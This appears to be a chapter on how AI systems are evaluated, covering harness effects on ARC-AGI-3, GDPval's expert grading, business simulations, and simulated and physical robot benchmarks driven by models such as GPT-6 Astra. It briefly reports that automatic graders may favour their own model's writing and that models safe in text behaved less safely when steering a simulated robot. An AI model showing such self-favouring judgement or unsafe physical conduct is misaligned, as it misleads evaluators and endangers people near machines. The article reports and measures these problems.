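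OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and short notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

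The foundation had good reason to keep its harness plain, because researchers can write so much of a strategy into a harness that the score reflects their intelligence more than the model's. With one harness built around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. But OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about these games, and the people who set the human baseline could remember their thinking from one move to the next. The adapter therefore seems the fairer comparison with people. The standard harness is still useful for comparing models from different companies, and ARC Prize now reports both results.

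Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. When both models use the standard harness, the score rises from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a remarkable increase for two months.

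With the adapter, Astra saturated ARC-AGI-3 about six months after the benchmark's release. It used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation had expected people to keep needing fewer actions even after machines learned to win. People are still cheaper. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while the human testers received about $13 per game before bonuses.

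ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and a definite end. Even so, the test corrected something its designers had got wrong. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, argues on its podcast that even a benchmark that is saturated on release is valuable in this way, because it replaces an impression of progress with a measurement.

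### Running a small business

An ARC game takes a person a few minutes, while *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can run a simulated vending machine sensibly for months. Each step is simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, simulates a full year, and in its Arena version several agents compete, each running one machine.

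A business simulation is scored mainly by how much money the agent makes. An early mistake can therefore reduce what it earns later. For example, an agent that spends its cash on drinks that don't sell can't afford to restock the ones that do. In a coding test, by contrast, the agent can often rerun a program and fix the fault before anyone grades it. Money also has no maximum, so scores can keep rising after agents overtake people. But a final balance doesn't show which decisions were good. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer simulations of online shops and a supermarket, some of which trace gains and losses to particular actions.

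### Professional work and expert judges

A script can't judge the quality of a legal memo, so *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses judges from the same occupation. The OpenAI team had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turn their own work into 1,320 tasks, covering 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. The model gets a request, often with reference files, and must produce work such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or an engineering drawing. The published scores come from a subset of 220 tasks.

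In each blind comparison, an expert receives the request, the reference files, and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a professional and one by a model, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. For each task, the model produces three versions and three experts grade each one, which makes nine comparisons. If the model wins four, ties one and loses four, its win rate is 4/9, or 44%, but its share of wins and ties is 5/9, or 56%.

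OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as well as wins, so a model that wins as often as it loses against professionals usually scores above 50%, as is the case here. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, scored 47.6%, so it lost more often than it won. GPT-5.2 reached 70.9% by December 2025 (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*), which means it won more often than it lost unless more than about 42% of its comparisons were ties.

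Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model separately, with nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks (1,980 in total), would take about 2,000 hours of expert time. OpenAI also built an automatic grader, but it is less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because language models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

Experts also disagree. Patwardhan and colleagues counted two graders as agreeing fully if they gave the same verdict and half if one of them called a tie. Average agreement between experts was 71%, compared with the 50% expected if both picked winners by coin toss. The automatic grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time. When new experts looked at comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred its work in about 23% of their ratings. These disagreements partly average out over many comparisons, but a verdict on any single document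 is weak evidence.

A third weakness is that graders reward polish. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy and following instructions. OpenAI then told GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, and its win rate rose by five points. This was a real improvement, since more than half of GPT-5's PDFs had contained stray black squares, which a client would also object to. But anyone who treats the win rate as a measure of professional judgement will overestimate how much judgement has improved. Style can also reveal which model produced a document, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

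Even when a model has a high win rate, the time spent checking its work reduces the time saved. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and produced acceptable work 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, 11% less than working alone. At GPT-5.2's rate of 70.9%, with the other times unchanged, it would be about 231 minutes.

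The tasks are also better specified than most office work, since the request contains nearly everything the model needs. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length and left the model to find the missing context, GPT-5 did worse. OSWorld 2.0 adds this kind of difficulty with hidden information and a simulated user.

GDPval can remain useful even if professionals lose too often to serve as a baseline, because graders can compare models with each other instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) already runs a version that rates models using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Claude Fable 5 had a rating of 1932 in June. These ratings rank models against each other but don't measure how often a professional's work would still be better.

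### Evaluations without an answer key

Some work doesn't fit even this method. CRUX, a collaboration of researchers, evaluates AI in real settings where "success cannot be neatly specified or automatically graded", according to a description quoted by Epoch AI. It also collects earlier one-off experiments of this type. In one, a researcher at Epoch AI tried to hand over parts of their job to AI, including rebuilding the web interface of an economic model and writing a publishable article about a dataset.

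An experiment like this can reveal problems that a fixed task leaves out, such as an article that is accurate but has nothing interesting to say. But it is slow to repeat, and a different researcher with a different job might reach the opposite conclusion. CRUX's evaluations are therefore better suited to finding what goes wrong when AI does real work than to comparing two similar models.

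## Simulated robots

Physical tasks are easier to grade in a simulator, a program that calculates how a room, its contents and a robot would move. The simulator records exactly where everything is, so at the end of an attempt it can check whether all the cans are in the bin, however the robot got them there. Researchers can also restart an attempt from the same position as often as they like, and no real plate breaks when the robot drops one. They call such tasks embodied because a system does them by moving a real or simulated body through a physical setting.

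### From camera images to a score

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 household activities in 50 simulated scenes. For one activity, picking up trash, the simulator loads a house and places the robot, the litter and a bin in an arrangement that varies between attempts. The robot has a base that rolls in any direction, a torso that bends, and two arms with grippers. A program called a policy chooses its movements.

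The policy receives images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, the distance to each point in those images, and the positions of the robot's joints. It does not receive the object positions that the simulator uses for grading. Thirty times per simulated second, it must output 23 numbers that set the speed of the base, the angles of the joints and the opening of the grippers. The simulator then calculates what happens next and sends back new images. Under the 2026 rules, an attempt ends after 1.5 times the average time people took when steering the robot by remote control.

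The simulator then checks a list of goal conditions, such as whether a certain can is inside the bin. These lists can be wrong, like the hidden tests in coding benchmarks. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed attempts by a robot-control system called OpenRUA. In about a quarter of them, the list included a condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

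### Partial credit and full success

Like OSWorld 2.0, BEHAVIOR-1K produces both a partial credit score and a full success rate. If the goal has one condition for each of three cans on the floor, a robot that bins two cans earns 67% partial credit. *RoboHarness* (2026) lists an average partial credit of 66.7% on the trash task for the system that won a 2025 competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K. Over ten attempts with three conditions each, that would be 20 conditions out of 30. The robot could have reached that total by binning every can in six attempts, two cans in a seventh and none in the other three, for a full success rate of 60%. It could also have done so by leaving one can behind every time, for a full success rate of zero.

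The gap between the share of tasks finished and the share of steps completed tends to grow with the length of the task. If a task has ten steps, each step works 90% of the time and the first failure ends the attempt, the robot will finish the whole task in 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of attempts. On average it will still complete 59% of the steps.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge used 50 tasks that took people an average of 6.6 minutes each. Teams could train on 200 human demonstrations of each task. The winner, an independent team called Robot Learning Collective, earned 26.0% partial credit and fully completed 12.4% of its attempts, according to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* (2025). Each task had ten hidden test attempts, so the team fully completed 62 of 500. Five of the 18 entries never completed a task.

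Both leading teams started from π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Robot Learning Collective found that the tasks its robot never finished usually contained one very precise step that even human operators often got wrong. The training data contained only successful demonstrations, and when the robot missed an object, it closed its gripper on nothing and carried on. After the team added a rule that reopened a fully closed gripper, the robot began to try again.

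### The 2026 challenge

The second edition had 100 tasks, including the original 50, and a shorter time limit. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results from November. The North Star team won with 68.3% partial credit and a full success rate of 48.2%. It had come fourth in 2025, with 12.0% and 7.6%. He, Ye and colleagues came second with 61.5% and 41.2%.

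Little of this rise comes from the new tasks being easier. In He and colleagues' own tests, their system fully completed 38.1% of attempts on the 50 old tasks and 43.8% on the 50 new ones. Its rate on the old tasks is about three times that of the 2025 winner on the same tasks, though the conditions were not identical.

Their system is a world action model, which predicts the next few moments of video together with the robot's movements. They trained it on demonstrations of all 100 tasks, and this model alone completed 21.3% of attempts. Most of the remaining gain came from fitting the system to the challenge. They trained add-ons for groups of tasks and for skills such as picking and placing, built a separate model to estimate the robot's progress, and chose the best combination for each task. The 41% success rate is therefore good evidence of how the system handles known chores in new arrangements,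 but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a chore it has never practised.

A team can also make its robot look far better than it is by running the same attempts repeatedly and submitting only the best ones. To illustrate this, He and colleagues took the best result ever recorded for each starting arrangement, which raised their full success rate to 79.5%. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) rules forbid this selection and require one run of the final policy.

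Testing on this scale is slow. *Openpi Comet*, by the 2025 runners-up, reported that evaluating one task could take from an hour to nearly a day. By 2026, Robot Learning Collective could run 1,000 attempts in about 20 hours on eight machines, for about $300.

### LIBERO and memorised layouts

LIBERO is a simpler benchmark, in which a robot arm moves ordinary objects around a small scene such as a table. The best scores have passed 98%, so the original tests are saturated.

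*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) argued that much of this success came from memorization. LIBERO's test scenes closely resemble its training scenes, so a model can succeed by repeating a movement it learned for that layout, without working out where the object is. LIBERO-PRO changes the objects, their starting positions, the instructions or the surroundings. Models that scored above 90% on the original failed completely under some of these changes. Some still made the usual grasping movement after the target had been replaced by an unrelated object. Memorization inflates scores in much the same way as leaked test answers, although training on LIBERO's demonstrations is allowed.

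A program that locates an object before reaching for it should cope better when things move. Li and colleagues' system, ASPIRE, uses an agent to write and repair such programs. ASPIRE's success rate on LIBERO-PRO rose from 14% to 62% when the agent could examine a record of each attempt and reuse earlier fixes. Searching through variants of the programs added another 10 percentage points.

### Language models as robot controllers

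Researchers were using language models to direct robots by 2022. In SayCan, a system from that year, the model chose from a fixed set of skills that the robot had already learned. General models began to compete seriously with models built for robots after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Researchers didn't have to retrain Astra for a particular robot. They used a harness that sent it camera images and passed its commands to the robot, and they set this up in three main ways.

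In the simplest approach, direct control, the model looks at images and gives a target, such as a position for the left gripper. Ordinary software works out how to bend the joints to reach it, and the model then sees new images. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (Yao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 26 household, shop and factory tasks with a two-armed mobile robot. Astra, given a written description of one demonstration per task, fully completed 46.7% of attempts. A version of π0.5 trained on 6,600 demonstrations from the benchmark completed 41.4%, and the best robot model completed 55.3%. Astra completed 73.2% of attempts on short tasks, but only 27.3% on long tasks and 11.3% on tasks that required high precision.

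In the second arrangement, the model is a coding agent that controls the robot by writing programs. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the 2025 BEHAVIOR winners used this method for 14 tasks in the 2026 challenge. Astra first practised each task in the simulator, where it could save a scene, try a difficult grasp, check which goal conditions held and return to the saved scene. It also compared its movements with human demonstrations and wrote notes for later use. In the scored attempts, it could no longer return to a saved scene or see the goal conditions. It wrote short programs that called one tool to look, one to measure positions and one to move.

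Astra earned 63.9% partial credit on those tasks, compared with 10.8% for the team's own trained model. The gap would probably be much smaller over all 100 tasks, because the team chose tasks on which its model was weak and, in most cases, Astra had already done better. An attempt typically took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the movements alone, and cost tens of dollars. The team used its trained model for the other 86 tasks and finished ninth.

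The third arrangement lets the language model call a trained robot policy. The policy moves the robot for a while, then the language model checks the result and decides whether to call the policy again or take over. On EBench, this raised Astra's full success rate to 53.0% with π0.5 and 56.0% with a stronger policy, and cut the amount of text it processed per success by more than half. The 0.7-point gap between the higher figure and the best robot model's 55.3% could easily be chance over 510 attempts.

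Some of the remaining failures come from the handover between the language model and the policy. The policy always follows the instruction for the whole task, even if the language model is using it only to pick up a cup. Yao and colleagues also found that when the language model resumed control, it often failed to maintain the policy's grip, so the robot dropped things more often.

By October, general models were close to the best robot models in overall score on another benchmark, RoboColiseum, but had different strengths. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models with the same harness. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.3% overall and Astra 76.0%, compared with 77.5% for the leading robot model, Paimon. On following instructions, Astra scored 99.4% and Paimon 89.6%. On general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and opening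 doors, Paimon scored 66.1% and none of the four general models scored above 47%. The general models never completed the bowl-stacking task, mostly because the gripper kept missing the rim until the attempt ran out of steps.

### Why one model scored 29 and 82 on RoboDojo

RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a pair of robot arms, such as standing tubes in a rack. Published scores for GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark range from 29.0 to 81.9, but these two figures measure different things. The lower figure comes from the official harness, in which Astra controls the arms directly, and is an average over 2,100 attempts that includes partial credit. The higher figure is a full success rate from *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a study that gave Astra much more help. The full success rate in the official test was 22.5%, so the gap between the two tests is wider on that measure.

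Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *JustRUA*, investigated how much of the low score was due to the harness. They kept the official limit of 500 control steps, which is about 20 seconds of movement, and used a set of 111 attempts on which the official harness scored 29.7. Then they changed the harness in stages:

- The official harness discarded all but the latest images. Keeping all of them, in a session run by OpenAI's Codex software, raised the score to 34.7.
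- The motion planner occasionally sent an arm sweeping across the table. Stopping every movement after about 0.8 seconds, so that Astra could look again, raised the score to 38.0.
- Readings from the grippers, which help to show whether the fingers are holding something, brought it to 39.8.
- Estimates of distance, which a separate model made from the camera images, brought it to 42.4.
- In the last stage Astra could write code to calculate positions, and there was no longer a limit of 100 decisions per attempt. The score reached 50.3, with a full success rate of 43.3%.

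In the tube task, Astra's code located a tube by tracing lines from points in the camera image down to the table. Its next command put the gripper 1.2 mm from the calculated position, and it eventually stood all three tubes in the rack. With estimated distances but no code, the same setup had scored 40. Some of the smaller gains in the list may be chance, but a 20-point rise with no change in the model's training is good evidence that the official score understated what Astra could do.

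The study behind the 81.9% also changed the test conditions. Astra studied the benchmark's training demonstrations in advance and prepared notes and reusable code for each task. It could also take up to ten times the official step limit. The study reports that the extra steps roughly tripled the success rate, so the rate under the official limit must have been about 27%.

| Test of GPT-6 Astra | Partial credit | Full success rate | Demonstrations | Step limit |
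|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 29.0 | 22.5% | No | Official |
| Wang and colleagues' final harness | 50.3 | 43.3% | No | Official |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Not given | About 27% | Yes | Official |
| Same study, more steps | Not given | 81.9% | Yes | Up to ten times official |

Even the success rates in the table aren't strictly comparable, because the harnesses differ and Wang and colleagues used a smaller set of attempts. But most of the rise to 81.9% clearly came from extra time to notice and correct mistakes.

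Researchers disagree about whether using the demonstrations is fair. Wang and colleagues exclude them because they come from the tasks being scored. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* allows them because robot models train on the same material. That is reasonable for comparing Astra with those models. However, the study's main chart also compares Astra's result after ten times as many steps with other systems' results under the official limit, which this reasoning does not justify. The study's tests on physical robots also showed that extra attempts help much less when motors overheat and dropped objects stay where they fall.

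More steps also take more time. An extended RoboDojo attempt took more than three hours on average, and the simulation paused whenever Astra was reasoning. Another experiment combined Astra with π0.5, a trained policy. π0.5 alone succeeded in 6.9% of attempts, and Astra with demonstrations succeeded in 29.7%. When π0.5 proposed movements and Astra checked them before the robot carried them out, the success rate was 54.2%, but Astra processed about twice as much text as it did without π0.5.

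### A humanoid with dishes and laundry

Having one tester run every model under the same conditions removes much of this confusion. In November 2026 Artificial Analysis launched AA-Robotics-Sim, which uses a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Its ten tasks range from playing a melody on a toy piano to loading a washing machine. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then makes ten scored attempts in new rooms with different layouts and lighting.

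GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), with 71.0 out of 100, including partial credit. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol 53.7. Astra fully succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Fable in 43 and Sol in 41.

Astra succeeded in every attempt at four tasks: playing the piano, using an abacus, fitting a part to a cart and walking to a goal. Every other model tested also succeeded in every attempt at walking to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. It succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts at the other six. Across all the models, only five dishes were in the dishwasher rack at the end of 90 attempts, and no laundry was in the machine at the end of any attempt. A total of 71 is therefore a poor guide to how useful the robot would be in a kitchen. The piano and abacus tasks require working out an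 answer and making a few precise touches, while laundry requires a hand to gather soft items that change shape.

### Robot scores and coding scores

If language models control robots by writing code, models that are better at coding should also be better at controlling robots. Playground, a company that sells evaluations of robot models, tested this with its Robot Intelligence Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, including some on real robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between the index ratings of 21 language models and their scores on 13 coding benchmarks. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rankings put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the orders had no tendency to agree.

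The newest leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, do better with robots than their coding scores predict. Playground fitted a trend to 13 models released before October 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above it and Claude Fable 5.2 190 points. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark, so 382 points means roughly nine times the odds. The newest Gemini and Kimi models are close to the trend.

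Playground believes that developers have started to train their models specifically for robot use, and the scores fit that explanation. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the average coding percentile rose by only 7 points while the robot rating rose by 317. Google's Gemini 4 models gained 20 percentile points in coding between two versions, but only 70 points with robots. However, Playground's data cannot show what the developers did, and the RoboDojo results suggest that better harnesses could also produce gains. The trend is based on only 13 models, so a few new results could change it. Playground has a commercial interest in making robot benchmarks look eventful, though it also reports that the leading systems are still slow, expensive and unable to finish most tasks on real robots.

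### Behaviour that the score leaves out

A simulator's goal conditions usually cover little beyond the result the instruction asked for. To see how the robot behaved during its attempts, Wang and colleagues had another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, review videos and logs of 42 RoboDojo attempts for each version of their harness. With full history and short movements, the robot dropped objects 26 times and closed its gripper on nothing 47 times. When Astra had to give each movement as a distance from the current position, the arm hit objects 20 times instead of 7, but the score fell by only about four points. Estimated distances made failed grasps much rarer but did not reduce drops.

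Some of this behaviour would matter in a home even if the robot finished its task. In a trial of a more realistic benchmark, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that Astra could focus on the current step and leave a refrigerator open. Anthropic also reported in December 2026 that models that behaved safely in text behaved less safely when steering a simulated robot. Developers therefore can't rely on text-based safety tests alone when they connect a model to a machine.

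## Trials on physical robots

Success rates on physical robots are hard to compare between laboratories because test conditions can change a score even when the policy controlling the robot stays the same. A simulator can return every object to its exact starting position between attempts, but on a physical robot a person resets the objects by hand and may leave a cup a centimetre from where it was. Daylight also changes, cameras shift, grippers wear, and even two new arms of the same model differ slightly.

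Physical trials are also expensive because they need hardware and someone to reset the scene. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* describes a household robot competition at Meta that drew entries from about 60 teams. The organisers briefly tested three entries in a real apartment and ran the rest only in simulation.

### What 20 attempts can show

If a robot puts a mug in a sink in 12 of 20 attempts, its success rate is 60%, with a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20), or 11 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 39% to 81%. If a second robot also makes 20 attempts, their success rates must differ by about 30 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Narrowing the interval to five points either side would take about 370 attempts, or more than 60 hours at ten minutes per attempt, including the reset.

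This formula fails when every attempt has the same result. After 11 failures in 11 attempts, it gives a standard error of zero, as if the robot could never succeed. The Wilson interval, a better method, gives a range of 0% to 26% for those 11 failures and 39% to 78% for the mug. For n failures in n attempts, its upper limit is 3.84/(n + 3.84).

Both methods assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. If a motor heats up during the afternoon, the real uncertainty is larger.

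### RoboArena's blind comparisons

*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) compares robot policies at seven academic institutions without trying to make their laboratories identical. All the evaluators use the same type of robot, a single arm on a movable table. For each comparison, a central server picks two policies at random and does not reveal which they are. The evaluator arranges some objects, types an instruction and runs both policies from nearly the same starting position. The evaluator then gives each policy a progress score from 0 to 100, chooses the better one and explains the choice.

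Poor light or a worn gripper affects both policies in a pair about equally, so comparisons from different rooms can go into one ranking. The usual way to combine them is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each policy a strength. If two policies have strengths a and b, the first wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). A lead of 1 means winning 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88%. But this model has no term for the task. If a task is so hard that both policies fail completely, the evaluator's preference is close to a guess. Atreya and colleagues therefore added terms for the difficulty of different groups of tasks and for how well each policy handles each group. Their algorithm infers the groups from the preferences alone.

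To check the method, evaluators also ran the other five policies after each of the 612 comparisons, for a total of 4,284 attempts. The ranking from pairs was closer to the ranking from all attempts than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks was. This check favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking uses the same scenes as the pairs. Still, about 100 pairs were enough for a good ranking, which is roughly as many attempts as a conventional test would need.

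RoboArena's ranking doesn't show how often the winner would finish a given task. It is also poorly suited to isolating a single cause of failure, such as a new camera angle, because evaluators may change everything from one comparison to the next. The ranking depends on volunteer teams, which earn comparisons for their own policies by running comparisons for others. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us* reports that some teams did not complete all their assigned comparisons. Hiding the policies' names does little to prevent bias if evaluators can choose which results to submit. The leaderboard now marks policies that have few comparisons.

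Artificial Analysis runs the physical trials for AA-Robotics v0.1, which it previewed in October 2026, on robot arms in its own laboratory. A single laboratory can keep conditions more consistent than several can, but the results then come from only one setting.

### The Humanoid Olympics

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot builders with 15 household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Robots at the time learned mostly from people who steered them through a short job hundreds of times. They had little sense of touch or force, and Holson guessed that they were accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels. He chose tasks that he thought would require more capable robots.

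| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push open a door with a round knob and go through | Push open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through | Pull open a self-closing door with a lever handle and go through |
| Laundry | Fold a T-shirt that starts inside out | Turn a sock inside out | Hang up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out, and fasten a button |
| Tools | Clean a window with a spray bottle and paper towels | Make a peanut butter sandwich | Find the right key on a ring and turn it in a lock |
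| Fingertips | Roll up matched socks | Use a dog waste bag | Peel an orange without tools |
| Wet work | Wipe a counter with a wet sponge | Clean peanut butter off the robot's own hand | Wash a greasy pan |

To win a medal, a general-purpose robot has to work on its own in one uncut video at normal speed. It may take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

Holson expected someone to get through the round-knob door by December, and IHMC Robotics did it in October, in 18 seconds. He estimated that the dress shirt task was three to ten years away. He later explained in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that he had aimed for some bronze tasks to be completed in the first month or two and for silver and gold to follow over the next six months, though the hardest might take a year or a year and a half.

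Robots completed most of the tasks within about three months. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (22 December 2025), from Physical Intelligence, the company that makes π0.5, shows the company's robots winning gold in three events and silver in the other two. Scientific American counts 11 of the 15 tasks as completed. The company's post treats ten as successes and excludes an orange that its robot peeled with a metal tool, because the rules forbid tools. The robot couldn't do the dress shirt task because its gripper is too wide to fit inside a sleeve. A robot from another company, Sunday Robotics, rolled the socks.

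Physical Intelligence further trained π0.6, a vision-language-action model already trained on a broad range of robot data, on each task. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of new data. On average, the robots succeeded in 52% of attempts and got 72% of the way through a task. A medal requires only one video of a successful attempt, so a robot can win gold on a task it fails about half the time.

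Physical Intelligence gave the same extra training to an ordinary image-and-text model with no earlier robot training. It never completed a task, and got 9% of the way through on average. The company concludes that large-scale robot training is essential. That is a fair conclusion about small models with a few hours of practice, but GPT-6 Astra later did some physical tasks without any training for the particular robot.

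Holson had thought that turning a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensors, which the robots lacked. But their wrist cameras are close enough to the fingers to show rubber bending or bread sinking under a knife, and the model can estimate the force from that. He warned that a different table, lighting or sock might make the robot fail. He estimated that each step towards handling such changes takes about ten times as much data, which turns days of collection into weeks or months. The 52% success rate therefore applies to the company's own set-ups, and the rate in an unfamiliar home could be much lower.

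Holson has since released a harder set of tasks. One of them, a silver-medal task, requires the robot to cook a sunny-side-up egg and put it on a plate.

### Ember-0 and RoboDojo-RC

By autumn 2026, some testers were running enough physical attempts to measure progress between two versions of a model. The robotics company XDOF runs its Ember-0 benchmark on six two-armed stations in parallel, according to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026). The stations can run 480 attempts in one day, 30 for each of the 16 tasks. People then label the completed steps, failed grasps and collisions.

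GPT-6 Astra completed 19.6% of its 480 attempts, and two months later GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of the same number. Chance can't explain a rise that large over so many attempts. A single task, picking up bread with tongs, accounts for 5 of the 21.6 points, as its success rate rose from 10% to 90%.

GPT-6.2 Astra also tied a knot and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done on Ember-0 before. All 143 earlier attempts at the T-shirt had failed, so by the Wilson formula their average success rate was probably below 3%. These robots have no sense of touch, and they can't adjust a movement while the model works out the next one. The average wait fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 seconds between the two models. XDOF expects Ember-0 to be saturated soon, although the best model still fails more than half its attempts.

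The simulated tests with scores from 29 to 82 came from RoboDojo, which also has a real-robot version called RoboDojo-RC. Its easiest tier now counts as finished. Playground reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model use.

Those figures include the time and money spent on failed attempts. If one attempt in ten succeeds, a single attempt takes about three minutes and costs about $11.50. A higher success rate would make each completed task much cheaper, even if the model were no faster. But the calculation leaves out the work of resetting the scene after each failure. It also doesn't account for failures that rule out another attempt, such as a home robot breaking a glass.

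Other physical trials of GPT-6 Astra were slower. 虎嗅网's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026) reports that the model needed four hours and $55 to put a pen in a pen holder. It got a block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but completed a round puzzle only twice. Each decision took an average of 18.56 seconds, so two decisions would take slightly longer than the 37 seconds a BMW production line allows for loading a part.

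Researchers told Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is far too large to run on the robot itself. Faster inference would speed up its reactions, but the robot would still need a connection to a data centre, and probably a small model on board in case that connection failed.

### From simulation to a real plug

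Simulated tests can miss failures caused by noisy perception, complicated contact between objects, hardware limits and delays, according to *ManipArena* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2026). Most of these problems appeared when the SenseNova study, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*, moved Astra from simulators to eight physical robots. The model had succeeded in more than 95% of attempts on the simulated LIBERO tests when given demonstrations and extra steps.

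Astra got no demonstrations for the physical robots. People gave it written information instead, such as where the cameras were and how far each joint could turn. Most trials were limited to 60 minutes. An operator held an emergency stop, and a person decided whether the robot had succeeded. The ranges below are Wilson intervals calculated from the study's counts.

| Physical task | Successes | 95% range |
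|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing rigid objects | 17 of 18 | 74% to 99% |
| Folding cloth, on one robot | 2 of 4 | 15% to 85% |
| Navigating and searching, on one robot | 9 of 23 | 22% to 59% |
| Inserting a plug, on three robots | 0 of 11 | 0% to 26% |

The cloth result is nearly useless as an estimate. But Astra is clearly much better at moving solid objects than at inserting plugs, since the ranges for those two tasks are far apart. Inserting a plug leaves very little room for error. *RoboDojo* (2026) notes that in its own insertion tasks, a small mistake in the gripper's path can stop the part from going in.

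On physical robots, a mistake often ended the trial. Two of three attempts with the plug on one robot arm ended because of a collision fault in the joints, which the model had no way to clear. A finger on another robot pushed against an object until the finger heated to 62 °C. A wheeled robot had to collect flowers in another task, but both runs stopped when its torso overheated.

A physical robot's surroundings also keep changing while its model reasons. On a humanoid, Astra spent about 90% of each run reasoning, and one attempt to move an object took more than an hour. To test the effect of such delays, the SenseNova team built a simulated apartment where time keeps passing while the model reasons. While monitoring a frying egg, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once the egg had set, but the burner stayed on for about 90 more seconds and the egg charred.

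Astra had demonstrations in simulation but not on the physical robots, so the drop can't be attributed to physics alone. With a pair of many-jointed hands, Astra failed all three grasps when it had to work out the finger positions itself, but succeeded in all three when it could use grasping routines written by a person. In another task, one arm held a flower over a vase, but its wrist camera couldn't see the opening. Without help, Astra moved the other arm until that arm's camera could see it, then put the flower in.

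Simulation can rank policies correctly even if its success rates are too high. NVIDIA reports that rankings on RoboLab, its simulated benchmark, correlate strongly with RoboArena's rankings from physical robots. RoboLab's list includes some very weak policies, and telling weak policies from strong ones is easier than ranking several good ones. The correlation therefore supports using simulation for early comparisons, but gives little reason to expect a given success rate on a real robot.

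### Robots' Last Exam

Most of the tasks so far are single chores that begin with everything in place. Robots' Last Exam, which opened to the public on 28 November 2026, uses simulated workplaces to test complete jobs, such as making a latte, preparing milk tea and scanning groceries at a till. Its developers started from a database of occupations, then used staff manuals, recipes and videos of people at work to decide what each job requires. The agent receives an order without step-by-step instructions. To make a latte, it has to grind and press the coffee, brew it, prepare the milk and pour.

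The simulated machines work like real ones. A barcode scanner, for instance, adds an item to the bill only if the code is in its view. Before including a job, the developers had a reference agent complete it, though that agent could read the simulator's internal state.

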